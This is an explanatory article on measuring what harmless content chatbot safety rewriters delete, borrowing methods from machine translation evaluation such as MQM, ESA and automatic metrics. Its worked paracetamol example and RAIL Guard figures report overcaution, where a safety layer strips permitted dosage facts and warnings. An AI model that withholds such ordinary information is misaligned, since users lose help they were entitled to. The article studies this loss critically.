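# Measuring the meaning lost in safety rewrites, with lessons from machine translation evaluation

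## What a safety rewrite is and what can be lost in it

Many chatbots have a safety layer, software that checks each of the language model's replies before the user sees it. Usually, the layer blocks a reply that fails the check. Some layers instead change the reply by paraphrasing it, removing toxic wording or editing the passage that failed the check. A safety rewrite is the changed reply, which the user sees in place of the original.

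Unlike a refusal, which shows the user that something is missing, a safety rewrite reads like an ordinary answer. Someone who never saw the original cannot tell which harmless details it removed along with the harmful ones. This loss is one drawback of the safety measure, and measuring it requires comparing the meaning of two texts, a problem machine translation researchers have worked on for decades.

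### The path of a reply

In a safety rewrite, a model generates a reply, a checker flags it, a rewriter changes it, and the system delivers the result. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Its checker scores each reply from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and transparency. In the experiments, a reply with an overall score under 7.0 went to the rewriter with notes on which dimensions had failed and why. The checker then scored the new version, and the loop could run up to three times. The paper proposes this as a replacement for blocking, though the variant with a separate rewriting model cut rated usefulness by 22.3%.

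A flagged reply is not necessarily dangerous. Of the 4,276 replies in the same experiments, 0.9% failed on safety in the narrow sense, while 93.0% failed on transparency, which covers explaining the reasoning, admitting limits and citing sources. A rewriter that acts on this feedback will add text as well as remove it.

*FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general form of such a rewrite, though it deals with factual errors rather than safety. A language model answers the user's input x with a reply ŷ. A critic model turns the pair (x, ŷ) into feedback c, which may be a number or a written comment. A refine model then turns (x, ŷ, c) into the new reply. Harmless content can disappear if the critic flags a passage that was fine, or if the refine model changes more than the feedback required.

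### Kinds of rewriter

The loosest method is whole-reply paraphrase, in which a model is given the text and an instruction and rewrites all of it. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tried this on single sentences, using a prompt that asked for a respectful and appropriate version with as much of the original meaning as possible. Such a prompt does not link parts of the output to parts of the input, so a detail can disappear without leaving a visible gap.

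Detoxification has the narrower aim of removing insulting or obscene wording while keeping the message. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a shared task in which teams detoxified user posts in 15 languages. The organisers limited the task to explicit toxicity, meaning offensive words in a text that still has neutral content. That limit makes the job much easier, because a rude product review is still a review without the swearing, whereas instructions for making a weapon may have no neutral message to keep.

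A third approach uses a second model trained to correct the reply. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model to copy, using examples where the right output was the original answer unchanged. They then trained it to correct, using triples of question, original answer and corrected answer. The small model needs no access to the first model's parameters, so it can correct replies from a commercial system.

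*Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. The corrector copies a good sentence or rewrites a bad one, then passes the result back to the first model, which continues from there. After the first correction, the model is continuing a text it did not write, so there is no complete original reply to compare with the corrected one. Measuring what was lost requires running the first model again without the corrector.

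Span editing is the most local method. A detector marks the harmful words and the rewriter changes only those. Park tested this too, supplying the harmful spans along with the sentence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method using LLaDA-Guard, a model built to judge whether prompts and replies are safe. The model's scores also show which words contribute to the risk, and the team used them to rewrite unsafe prompts into safe ones. This edits the user's prompt rather than the model's reply.

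These categories overlap in practice. The separate rewriter in RAIL Guard, for example, is a second model that rewrites the whole reply.

### The parallel with translation

For measurement, the original reply corresponds to the source text in translation, and the rewrite corresponds to the translated text. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the second text means the same as the first.

The main testing ground for such decisions is WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers give teams unseen documents to translate, and people judge the translations. WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs for the 2026 edition in Budapest, from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a separate task that tests automatic systems for evaluating translations.

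Unlike a translation, a safety rewrite is in the same language as the original, so the rewriter can copy text unchanged. A word-for-word copy is useless as a translation, but as a safety rewrite it loses no meaning, though it also removes nothing unsafe. Any measure of closeness to the original therefore gives higher scores to rewriters that change less.

Safety rewrites also lack a reference, the trusted version against which translation metrics have traditionally compared an output, because nobody writes a model answer for each reply in live traffic. Even a reference might not help much. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) studies rewrites that change a text's tone but keep its content, and points out that many good rewrites may not resemble the reference. Translation evaluation is also moving away from human references. WMT planned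 to do without them for many of its 2026 language pairs.

The most troublesome difference from translation is that a safety rewrite is supposed to remove some of the meaning. A translator should normally keep all of it, so even a perfect safety rewrite contains an omission error by translation standards.

### Counting the loss

To count the loss, an annotator first divides the original reply into units. A sensible unit is one statement that a reader could check or act on by itself. The annotator then marks each unit "remove" if the safety policy bars it and "keep" if not, regardless of what the checker flagged. If the checker flags a harmless sentence by mistake and the rewriter deletes it, the deletion is still unintended loss.

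Next, the annotator looks for each kept unit in the rewrite. It may be intact. It may be missing, or weakened, so that it survives in a vaguer form that the reader can do less with. Or it may be altered, so that the rewrite now states something different. The annotator also counts additions, which are statements in the rewrite with no basis in the original. The unintended loss is then

L = missing + weakened + altered + additions

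Dividing the first three terms by the number of kept units gives the share of harmless content that the rewrite damaged. Additions are better reported alongside that share than within it, because a rewrite can contain any number of them. Units marked "remove" that remain in the rewrite are residual harm, which should be counted separately and excluded from L.

Most of these categories have a precedent in the work of Pauli and colleagues, who planted deletions, substitutions and insertions in their test sentences, following earlier work on text simplification. They did not include weakening, but it matters here because making a text vaguer is an easy way to make it safer. When GPT-4o edited unsafe replies in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), it replaced dangerous items with harmless ones in some cases and made instructions for producing drugs less specific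 in others. In one failed edit, it left the content unchanged and added a note that the scenario was fictional. That edit lost no harmless content but also removed no harm, which is why the two have to be counted separately.

Two of Park's examples illustrate the other categories. Both originals are insults between people, but the same kinds of error apply to chatbot replies. One accused someone of being a liar and a fraud. The whole-sentence rewrite suggested a possible misunderstanding and offered to clarify the situation, which counts as an addition because the original made no such offer. The other began "That was a dumb comment" and told the person to think before speaking. The span editor replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", which turned the criticism into praise.

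The second example also shows why units should be statements rather than words. "Dumb" carries an insult, which should go, and a negative judgment of the comment, which should probably stay. An annotator who marks the word as a single unit to remove will record a success even if the rewrite loses the judgment.

### A worked example: paracetamol

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the model replies:

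> Adults can take up to eight 500mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours. If you weigh under 50kg, you may need less. Avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.

The facts are right. *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service last reviewed in March 2026, gives the same maximum dose, the same exception for people under 50kg and the same warning about cold and flu remedies. *Paracetamol*, from Ireland's Health Service Executive, gives all three too.

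Now suppose the safety layer flags the reply, perhaps because it contains a drug dose, and the user receives this instead:

> Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol.

Under a policy that allows ordinary medical information, all the units carry the mark "keep".

| Unit in the original reply | Mark | State in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| At most eight 500mg tablets in 24 hours | Keep | Weakened: a recommended dose exists, but the figure is gone |
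| People under 50kg may need less | Keep | Missing |
| Avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol | Keep | Missing |

So L = 2 missing + 1 weakened + 0 altered + 0 additions = 3, and the share of content that should have been kept but was missing or weakened is 3 out of 3, or 100%. If a weakened unit counts as half lost, the share is 2.5 out of 3, or about 83%.

The result depends as much on how the units are marked as on how they are counted. Suppose the policy bars dose figures, perhaps because the user hinted at self-harm earlier in the conversation. The first unit then becomes an intended removal, which leaves two kept units and lowers L to 2. The share is still 100%, because the rewrite dropped both warnings and the policy gave no reason to drop either.

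Counting every unit equally is crude because some units matter more than others. The warning about cold remedies is arguably the most valuable sentence in the reply. Without it, a person could follow the rewrite exactly and still take the recommended doses of both the tablets and a cold remedy. The NHS advises against that combination because it can lead to taking too much, which can be dangerous.

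In translation evaluation, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as the grammatical correctness and naturalness of a text, and adequacy as how well it conveys the meaning of its source. The rewrite is perfectly fluent, but its adequacy is close to zero, and a judge who saw only the rewrite would have no reason to suspect that meaning had been lost.

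A reference would be a version of the reply that a pharmacist had written in advance, removing the barred content and keeping everything else. Without one, an evaluator can compare the rewrite only with the original reply. This is called reference-free scoring, or quality estimation.

The 100% loss is a segment-level result because it describes a single text. A system-level result averages over many texts. If a layer rewrote 1,000 replies, left the kept content of 950 intact and treated the other 50 like the paracetamol answer, its average loss would be 5%. That average is useful for comparing two layers, but it is a poor measure of how much the 50 users lost. Researchers also test automatic metrics at both levels by checking how well the scores agree with human judgments, which is called meta-evaluation.

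### Why similarity to the original is not enough

Computing the similarity between the original and the rewrite is faster than marking units by hand, but a similarity score can't separate unwanted loss from intended removal, because it doesn't use the marks. For example, a reply might have one harmful and one harmless sentence of equal length. If one rewriter deletes the harmful sentence and another deletes the harmless one, each keeps half the words. A word-overlap score rates the two rewrites equally, although the first is ideal and the second is the worst possible. A better model of meaning would not solve this, because the score would still not account for what the policy requires the rewriter to remove.

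Similarity can also stay high when a small change alters the meaning. If a rewriter changed "under 50kg" to "over 50kg" in the paracetamol reply, 27 of the 28 words would stay the same and the advice would be wrong for most adults. A careful paraphrase that kept every fact would share far fewer words with the original.

Pauli and colleagues used 500 rewrites to test whether automatic metrics agree with human judgments of content preservation. For each source sentence, they aimed to produce one version that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a content error. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, correlated with their ratings at −0.17. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context, correlated at 0.11. On the 50 detoxification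 samples, BLEU's correlation fell to −0.45, meaning that rewrites with higher BLEU scores tended to receive lower human ratings.

The test set was designed to expose this weakness. BERTScore averaged a respectable 0.69 on the output of ordinary rewriting systems, but Pauli and colleagues suspect this is because successful rewrites in those datasets happen to stay close to their sources. We can't assume the same of a safety layer that makes large changes on purpose.

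Adding a toxicity score to the similarity score does not fix the problem, because the similarity term still penalises intended removals. Park scored rewrites as λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × similarity and compared span editing with whole-sentence rewriting on 30 pairs. Span editing won 86.7% of the comparisons when only similarity counted (λ = 0) and 23.3% when only toxicity reduction counted (λ = 1), so the winner depended on λ.

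It works better to tell the evaluator which change was intended. When Pauli and colleagues gave a large Llama 3 model the source, the rewrite and the requested style, its scores correlated at 0.82 with the human ratings overall and at 0.72 on detoxification. They also tried a cheaper method, which asks how probable each word of the rewrite is under three instructions (rewrite in the requested style, paraphrase, repeat), takes the highest probability and averages the logarithms:

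C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

This reached 0.57 overall with an 8-billion-parameter model. It is probably a poor fit for the paracetamol case, though, because the sum runs over the words of the rewrite. The two missing warnings therefore add nothing to the sum, and a model would assign a high probability to "follow the recommended dose" in a safe version.

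## How people have judged translations, and how reliably

Meta-evaluation compares a metric with human ratings, so any fault in the ratings affects the assessment of the metric. Translation researchers have found many faults in their human ratings, and WMT has changed its rating procedure several times as a result.

### Scales, rankings and sliders

In the mid-2000s, judges usually scored machine translations on two five-point scales. They compared each translation with a reference and rated its adequacy from 1 (none of the meaning) to 5 (all of it) and its fluency from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless English).

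In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) examined these scales with more than 100 judges at that year's WMT workshop. The judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. Many made up their own rules or used the numbers only to rank translations. Their adequacy and fluency scores also rose and fell together, which suggested that people had trouble separating the two.

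It made sense to ask judges for rankings if they were ranking translations anyway. In the same study, judges saw a source sentence and a reference translation, and ranked up to five translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Denkowski (2010) notes that judges agreed more with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, when ranking than when using the scales. Ranking was WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016.

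A ranking doesn't show how good the top translation is, because the best of five bad translations still comes first. Judges also weren't very consistent. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported low agreement even when the same judge saw the same pair of translations twice.

WMT tried Direct Assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017. The judge reads one translation next to the source or a reference and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well it conveys the meaning. The organisers then adjust for harsh and lenient judges by standardising each person's scores:

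z = (score − that judge's mean) / that judge's standard deviation

This method gives each translation its own score and is simple enough for crowd workers. But judges give no reasons, so a score of 70 could mean one serious mistake or several clumsy phrases.

Ranking safety rewrites has the same limitation as ranking translations. If three rewriters all drop the warning about cold remedies, one of them still ranks first. Scores on a slider would show that all three did badly, but not that the missing warning was the reason.

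### Sentences and whole documents

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their Chinese–English system matched professional translators on WMT news articles. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences by Direct Assessment, and their scores for the human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations and choose the better of each pair. Excluding ties, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 choices when judging the adequacy of single sentences, and in 104 of 178 when judging whole documents, a significant preference. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used three different names for it, which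 someone reading the sentences separately could not have noticed.

The professionals judging adequacy couldn't tell human from machine translations in single sentences any better than the crowd had, so context probably mattered more than expertise for adequacy. The professionals judging fluency saw only the English texts, and they preferred the human version even in single sentences, in 106 of 172 choices. The experiment was small, with four translators judging adequacy and four judging fluency, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. The results are enough to undermine the parity claim, but the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

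Chatbot replies have the same problem. A rewriter might delete a warning that a later paragraph repeats, or a definition that later advice depends on. A judge has to read the whole reply to tell whether a cut damages it.

### Marking errors with MQM

In MQM, the judge reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, and labels it with a type, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the labels into a score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the usual weights, which are 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one:

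MQM penalty = (5 × major errors) + (1 × minor errors)

A segment with one major and two minor errors therefore has a penalty of 7. Some papers write this as −7, so that higher scores are better.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. This statistical choice doesn't show that a major error does a reader five times as much harm as a minor one.

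*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the evidence in favour of crowd workers came from older translation systems and might not apply to better ones. Freitag and colleagues' main experiment tested whether WMT's results were reliable. They took the WMT 2020 texts for English–German (1,418 segments) and Chinese–English (2,000 segments) and chose ten sets of translations for each, including some by humans. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors with the full document in view, and three of them covered each segment. Separate groups of crowd workers and professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

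The ranks below show how much depended on the judges.

| Translation | WMT 2020 judges | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English, second human translation | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese–English, DiDi NLP system | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP system | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

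Under MQM, every human translation scored better than every machine translation. WMT's ranking correlated only weakly with the MQM ranking for English–German, and negatively for Chinese–English. Several automatic metrics agreed with the experts' MQM scores better than WMT's human scores did.

Expertise seems to explain most of the change, because professionals using the simple scale ranked the systems in nearly the same order as professionals using MQM. Their scores for single segments agreed much less, with a correlation of about 0.5. The comparison with WMT is also flawed for Chinese–English, because WMT's crowd workers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source.

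The paraphrase is the most relevant case for safety rewrites. Linguists had reworded a human translation as heavily as they could while keeping it correct. WMT's judges for that language pair, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. A hurried judge could also give a low rating to a safety rewrite that keeps every fact but changes the wording. Freitag and colleagues suggest that marking errors helps prevent this, since a judge who dislikes an unusual phrase has to identify something wrong with it.

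Experts were not interchangeable, though. Their average penalties varied by roughly 20% around the mean for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English.

### A simpler version, and what hurried judges miss

MQM takes training and time. Its core list has 36 subcategories of error, some of which overlap. ESA, introduced in 2024, drops the categories. The judge marks each error as minor or major, using a special tag for missing content, then sets a slider from 0 to 100. As Lavie and colleagues explain, the guidance defines 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. The slider gives the final score, and the marks are meant to make the judge look for errors first. WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated in 2025, and MQM for the other two.

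Error marking only works if judges find the errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists re-annotate part of the English–Russian data from WMT 2024. The linguists had passed a translation test and an interview, and they had no time limit. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for WMT's judges. With the new annotations, the human translation rose from third to first on the overall score, and a system that had been second fell to fourth.

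The linguists also used a new protocol, with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency, so the judges were not the only difference. But Popov and colleagues had a second group use ordinary ESA, with some extra examples in the guidelines. This group, native Russian speakers with strong English but not necessarily any translation experience, marked 3.34 errors per segment. Choosing judges carefully and giving them time may therefore matter more than which protocol they use.

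The linguists found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, while WMT's judges had found only 21% of the errors the linguists marked. The difference therefore seems to be more about thoroughness than taste. More marks aren't necessarily better, though, because there is no answer key and some of the extra ones may be nitpicks.

### How far two judges agree

WMT collected two ESA judgments of every segment it evaluated in 2025. To measure agreement, it also gave all the judges for each language pair the same task. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports correlations between their scores from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, with English–Chinese at 0.23 and English–Icelandic at 0.69. Neither annotation speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement.

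*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the two sets of judgments using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all language pairs and types of text scored below this, although Almaghout and colleagues question whether the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task.

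Egyptian Arabic passed easily, with agreement values above 0.90, because so many translations had failed in the same obvious way. About 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the guidelines required a score of zero for those. Agreement could be just as high for a safety layer that turned many replies into flat refusals, but this would not show whether judges can recognise a weakened warning.

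Agreement on individual errors matters more for safety rewrites. Almaghout and colleagues measured it with F1, which is 1 when two judges mark the same errors and 0 when none of their marks match. In the 2025 ESA data, F1 was 0.45 when any overlap between error marks counted as a match, but only 0.20 for missing content. In MQM data from 2023, F1 was 0.36 for omissions and 0.26 for additions.

Those are the errors a safety rewriter is most likely to make, but they are fairly rare in translation. Omissions made up 3.6% of the errors that Freitag and colleagues counted for English–German and 8.6% for Chinese–English. The translation evidence is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most in safety rewriting. Judges may do better when both texts are in the same language, because they can compare them line by line without translating, but this needs testing.

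### Several versions side by side

For 2026, WMT planned a contrastive evaluation based on ESA, in which judges see several translations of the same document together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a protocol. The judge marks the errors in each translation and scores each translation separately in steps of 5, with fuller descriptions of what the scores mean. For example, a translation scoring 85 to 100 must convey the complete meaning and need little or no proofreading.

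They tested it on English–Japanese translations from ten sources, including a human, and varied how many translations appeared on the screen at once. Moving from one to three cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 points to 17.0. The gap was 19.0 with two or four translations, so they recommend three.

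Judges marked 1.5 errors per segment when they saw three versions at once and 1.9 when they saw one, so some of the time saved may have come from checking less carefully. Seeing three versions also didn't make judges more consistent with their own earlier scores. Translations scored lower when shown with a stronger one, but only by about half a point on average.

In 2025, Song and colleagues found a similar benefit when judges used MQM on two translations at once. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the judges agreed more about which translation was better and marked errors more consistently.

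Better instructions help even without the comparison. In a smaller test by Zouhar and colleagues, judges saw one translation at a time under either the old ESA guidelines or the new ones. Under the new guidelines, the gap between judges fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and judges marked more errors.

### A protocol for safety rewrites

A protocol for safety rewrites can take most of its parts from these methods, but it needs an extra step at the start. Before seeing the rewrite, the judge reads the user's question, the whole original reply and the written safety policy, then divides the reply into units and marks each one "keep" or "remove". A judge who already knows what the rewriter deleted may be tempted to decide that it should be removed.

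The judge then sees up to three rewrites at a time beside the original, in random order and without system names. The judge looks for each kept unit and records any damage, using the marks below. The last column gives the matching term in the unintended loss, L.

| Mark | Example | Term in L |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The warning about cold remedies is gone | Missing |
| Weakened warning | "Avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol" becomes "Be careful with other medicines" | Weakened |
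| Lost number | "Eight 500mg tablets" becomes "the recommended dose" | Weakened |
| Changed certainty | "You may need less" becomes "you need less" | Altered |
| Other change of meaning | "Under 50kg" becomes "over 50kg" | Altered |
| Addition | A new claim that most adults should avoid paracetamol | Addition |
| Intended removal | A dose figure is gone under a policy that bars it | None |

Judges should mark omissions in the original, because the omitted content doesn't appear in the rewrite. Freitag and colleagues likewise let their annotators mark omissions in the source text. Judges should also rate the severity of every mark except intended removals. Any "remove" units left in the rewrite still count as residual harm.

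Finally, the judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the rewrite preserves the kept content. The ESA anchors need new definitions for this. A score of 100 should mean that every kept unit is intact, even if the rewrite has rightly removed half the reply. A score of 66 should mean small losses, 33 substantial losses, and 0 that nothing useful is left.

Checking the judges is also worthwhile. WMT stopped using hidden quality checks in 2025 because they were costly and unreliable, and relied on the shared control task instead. For safety rewrites, the shared task could include an unchanged copy of one reply and a copy of another with a single warning removed. A judge who reports lost meaning in the unchanged copy or misses the removed warning needs more training.

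### The paracetamol rewrite under MQM weights

The original reply had three units, and the rewrite was "Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol." Freitag and colleagues define a major error as one that may mislead or confuse the reader, either because the meaning changes significantly or because the error is in an important part of the text. If the policy allows ordinary medical information, all three losses qualify:

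- Lost number (eight 500mg tablets in 24 hours): major, 5 points
- Omission (people under 50kg may need less): major, 5 points
- Omission (avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol): major, 5 points

The penalty is 15. On the 0 to 100 scale, the rewrite belongs near the bottom.

Under the policy that bars dose figures, the penalty drops to 10. The penalty also depends on how severe the judge considers each error. A more lenient judge might call the lost number minor, because the dose is on the packet, and arrive at 1 + 5 + 5 = 11.

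The way judges group errors can also change the result. The two missing warnings are next to each other, so a judge could highlight them as a single omission and give 5 points instead of 10. Dividing the reply into units beforehand prevents this and lets the score be adjusted for length. Three major losses add 15 points in any reply, which is 5 points per kept unit here but 0.75 in a reply with 20 kept units. Freitag and colleagues capped the number of errors at five per segment, which would be a mistake for long replies, where a rewriter could delete a dozen warnings and be penalized for only five.

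The "critical" severity may also be worth restoring. Freitag and colleagues left it out because its meaning depends on the application, and they were evaluating translation in general. A team testing a medical chatbot knows its application, so it could define a critical loss as one that might lead a reader who follows the rewrite into serious harm that the original would have prevented. The MQM standard recommends 1, 10 and 100 points for minor, major and critical errors. If the missing warning about cold remedies were critical and the other two losses major, the penalty would be 120, with 100 from the warning. Because these weights are so steep, it would be better to report critical losses as a separate count.

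### What remains hard

The hardest part of judging a safety rewrite is probably deciding what the rewriter should have removed. Translation judges can disagree about how serious an omission is, but they normally assume that everything in the source belongs in the translation. Judges of safety rewrites may disagree about what belongs in the rewrite. If one thinks the policy bars the paracetamol dose and another doesn't, their penalties for the same rewrite will differ by 5 points. The WMT agreement figures don't include this kind of disagreement, so they are no guide to its size.

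Evaluators should therefore measure agreement on the "keep" and "remove" marks separately from agreement on the losses. Where judges often disagree about the marks, the policy is probably too vague, and more training in spotting errors won't fix that. Evaluators can have a small group settle the marks for each reply and give them to the other judges. This makes the loss scores more consistent but also dependent on the group's reading of the policy, so evaluators should publish that reading with the results.

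Finding judges who know the subject is also difficult. WMT avoids the problem by choosing texts that people can evaluate without specialist knowledge, such as news and social media posts. Safety layers, however, are likely to act on medical, legal and chemical questions, where that knowledge matters most.

Ordinary readers can find some of the losses in a rewrite, such as a missing sentence about cold remedies, and a pharmacist can then decide how serious each one is. But ordinary readers will also mark some harmless changes as errors and miss some real errors. They might mark a change from "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen", though the two are names for the same drug. They might accept "other painkillers" as a paraphrase of "cold remedies that also contain paracetamol", though the warning would now cover different medicines. A pharmacist who saw only the marked losses would never find that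 error, so specialists also need to read a random sample of the rewrites that ordinary readers passed as intact.

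## How closely automatic scores follow human judges

The linguists who re-annotated WMT's English–Russian data worked at a median pace of 6.3 minutes per segment. At that pace, one expert would need 105 hours to check 1,000 safety rewrites, and a busy safety layer could produce that many in a morning. Most of the checking will therefore be done with automatic metrics. How far to trust them depends on what they compute and how closely their scores have followed human judges' scores.

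### What each kind of metric computes

The oldest metrics count overlap with a reference. BLEU takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the output and finds the share of each length that also appears in the reference. It combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words:

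BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. chrF compares sequences of up to six characters instead of words, so "tablet" gets partial credit against "tablets".

Embedding metrics give credit for synonyms too, because words with similar meanings have similar numerical representations, or embeddings. BERTScore matches each word of the output to the closest word in the reference, and vice versa, then combines the average similarity in each direction. YiSi-1 is similar but gives rarer words more weight, so "paracetamol" counts for more than "also".

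Trained metrics learn from human ratings. COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings, and a neural network predicts from these the rating a person would give. Its training data were mainly WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi does the same without a reference. MetricX-25 is a version of Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned first on Direct Assessment scores and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores.

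An LLM judge needs no such training. For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues gave 12 general models the same prompt, modelled on the ESA instructions, and asked for a score. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes another judge, TransRubric, which first checks a translation against a rubric and lists each problem with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100.

LLM judges have a practical advantage for evaluating safety rewrites because an evaluator can include the safety policy in the prompt, while the other metrics can't take the policy as input.

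### Pairwise accuracy, hard and soft

Suppose a team has four rewriters, A to D. Human judges give them average scores of 82, 78, 77 and 60 for preserving the kept content, and a metric gives them 80, 74, 76 and 55. The metric ranks five of the six pairs in the same order as the judges and reverses B and C, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83.

That treats the reversal as a full mistake, although the judges barely separated B from C. Soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA, takes the uncertainty into account. For each pair, a statistical test produces a p-value that is near 0 if the first rewriter is clearly better, near 0.5 if nothing separates the two, and near 1 if the second is clearly better. The evaluator runs the test once on the human scores and once on the metric's, and then computes

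SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

With plausible p-values, the example looks like this:

| Pair | p, human | p, metric | Same winner? | 1 − difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.92 |
| A and C | 0.06 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.98 |
| A and D | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |
| B and D | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | 1.00 |

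The last column adds up to 5.60, so SPA is 5.60/6, or 0.93. If the judges had been sure that B was better (p = 0.01) and the metric's scores had favored C just as strongly (p = 0.98), SPA would fall to 0.82, while pairwise accuracy would stay at 0.83.

Both measures describe averages over many texts. At segment level, WMT25 compared pairs of translations of the same segment and checked whether the metric and the judge both preferred the same one or both rated them as tied. Few metrics give two translations exactly the same score, so the procedure counts small differences as ties, using the cut-off that gives each metric the highest agreement with the judge. Because there are three possible outcomes, a score of 0.5 does not correspond to random guessing. A deliberately uninformative baseline at WMT25 used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a segment the same score. It was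 right only when the judge had recorded a tie, and it scored 0.193.

### From 2019 to 2024

For years WMT used Pearson correlation to measure agreement between metrics and human judges. It shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Metrics often did well on it but had more trouble telling good systems apart, a difficulty reflected in the subtitle of WMT's 2019 results paper, "Segment-Level and Strong MT Systems Pose Big Challenges".

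Part of the earlier success came from a flaw in the measure. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, credit Mathur and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a few unusually bad systems can dominate a Pearson correlation. For the four rewriters, the metric's correlation with the judges is 0.99 with D included and 0.87 without it, although the metric's scores for A, B and C are the same in both cases. Removing D also lowers pairwise accuracy from 0.83 to 0.67, because half of the six pairs involve D and almost any metric would get those right.

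Kocmi and colleagues introduced pairwise accuracy in 2021 because it matches the developer's decision about whether a new system is better than the old one. WMT used it from 2021 to 2023. In 2022 the organisers called on researchers to stop using BLEU because trained metrics matched human judgments much more closely.

By 2023 many of the translations came from large language models, but metrics trained on ratings of older systems still performed well. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 results strongly confirmed those of 2023. On a scale that averaged system-level and segment-level agreement, MetricX-24 scored 0.721 and COMET-22 0.688, while chrF scored 0.608 and BLEU 0.589. GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge, scored 0.711 without a reference.

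Those results covered three language pairs and only the better translation systems. The ranking looked settled, but within a narrow range of conditions.

### The older metrics return

WMT25 widened the range to 16 language pairs, and the order changed. These are the average results for the 14 pairs that had references:

| Metric | Kind | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
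| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at matching human rankings of systems, but it matched human judgments of single segments less closely than BLEU did. chrF, which does not model meaning, agreed with human judges more closely than COMET-22 at both levels.

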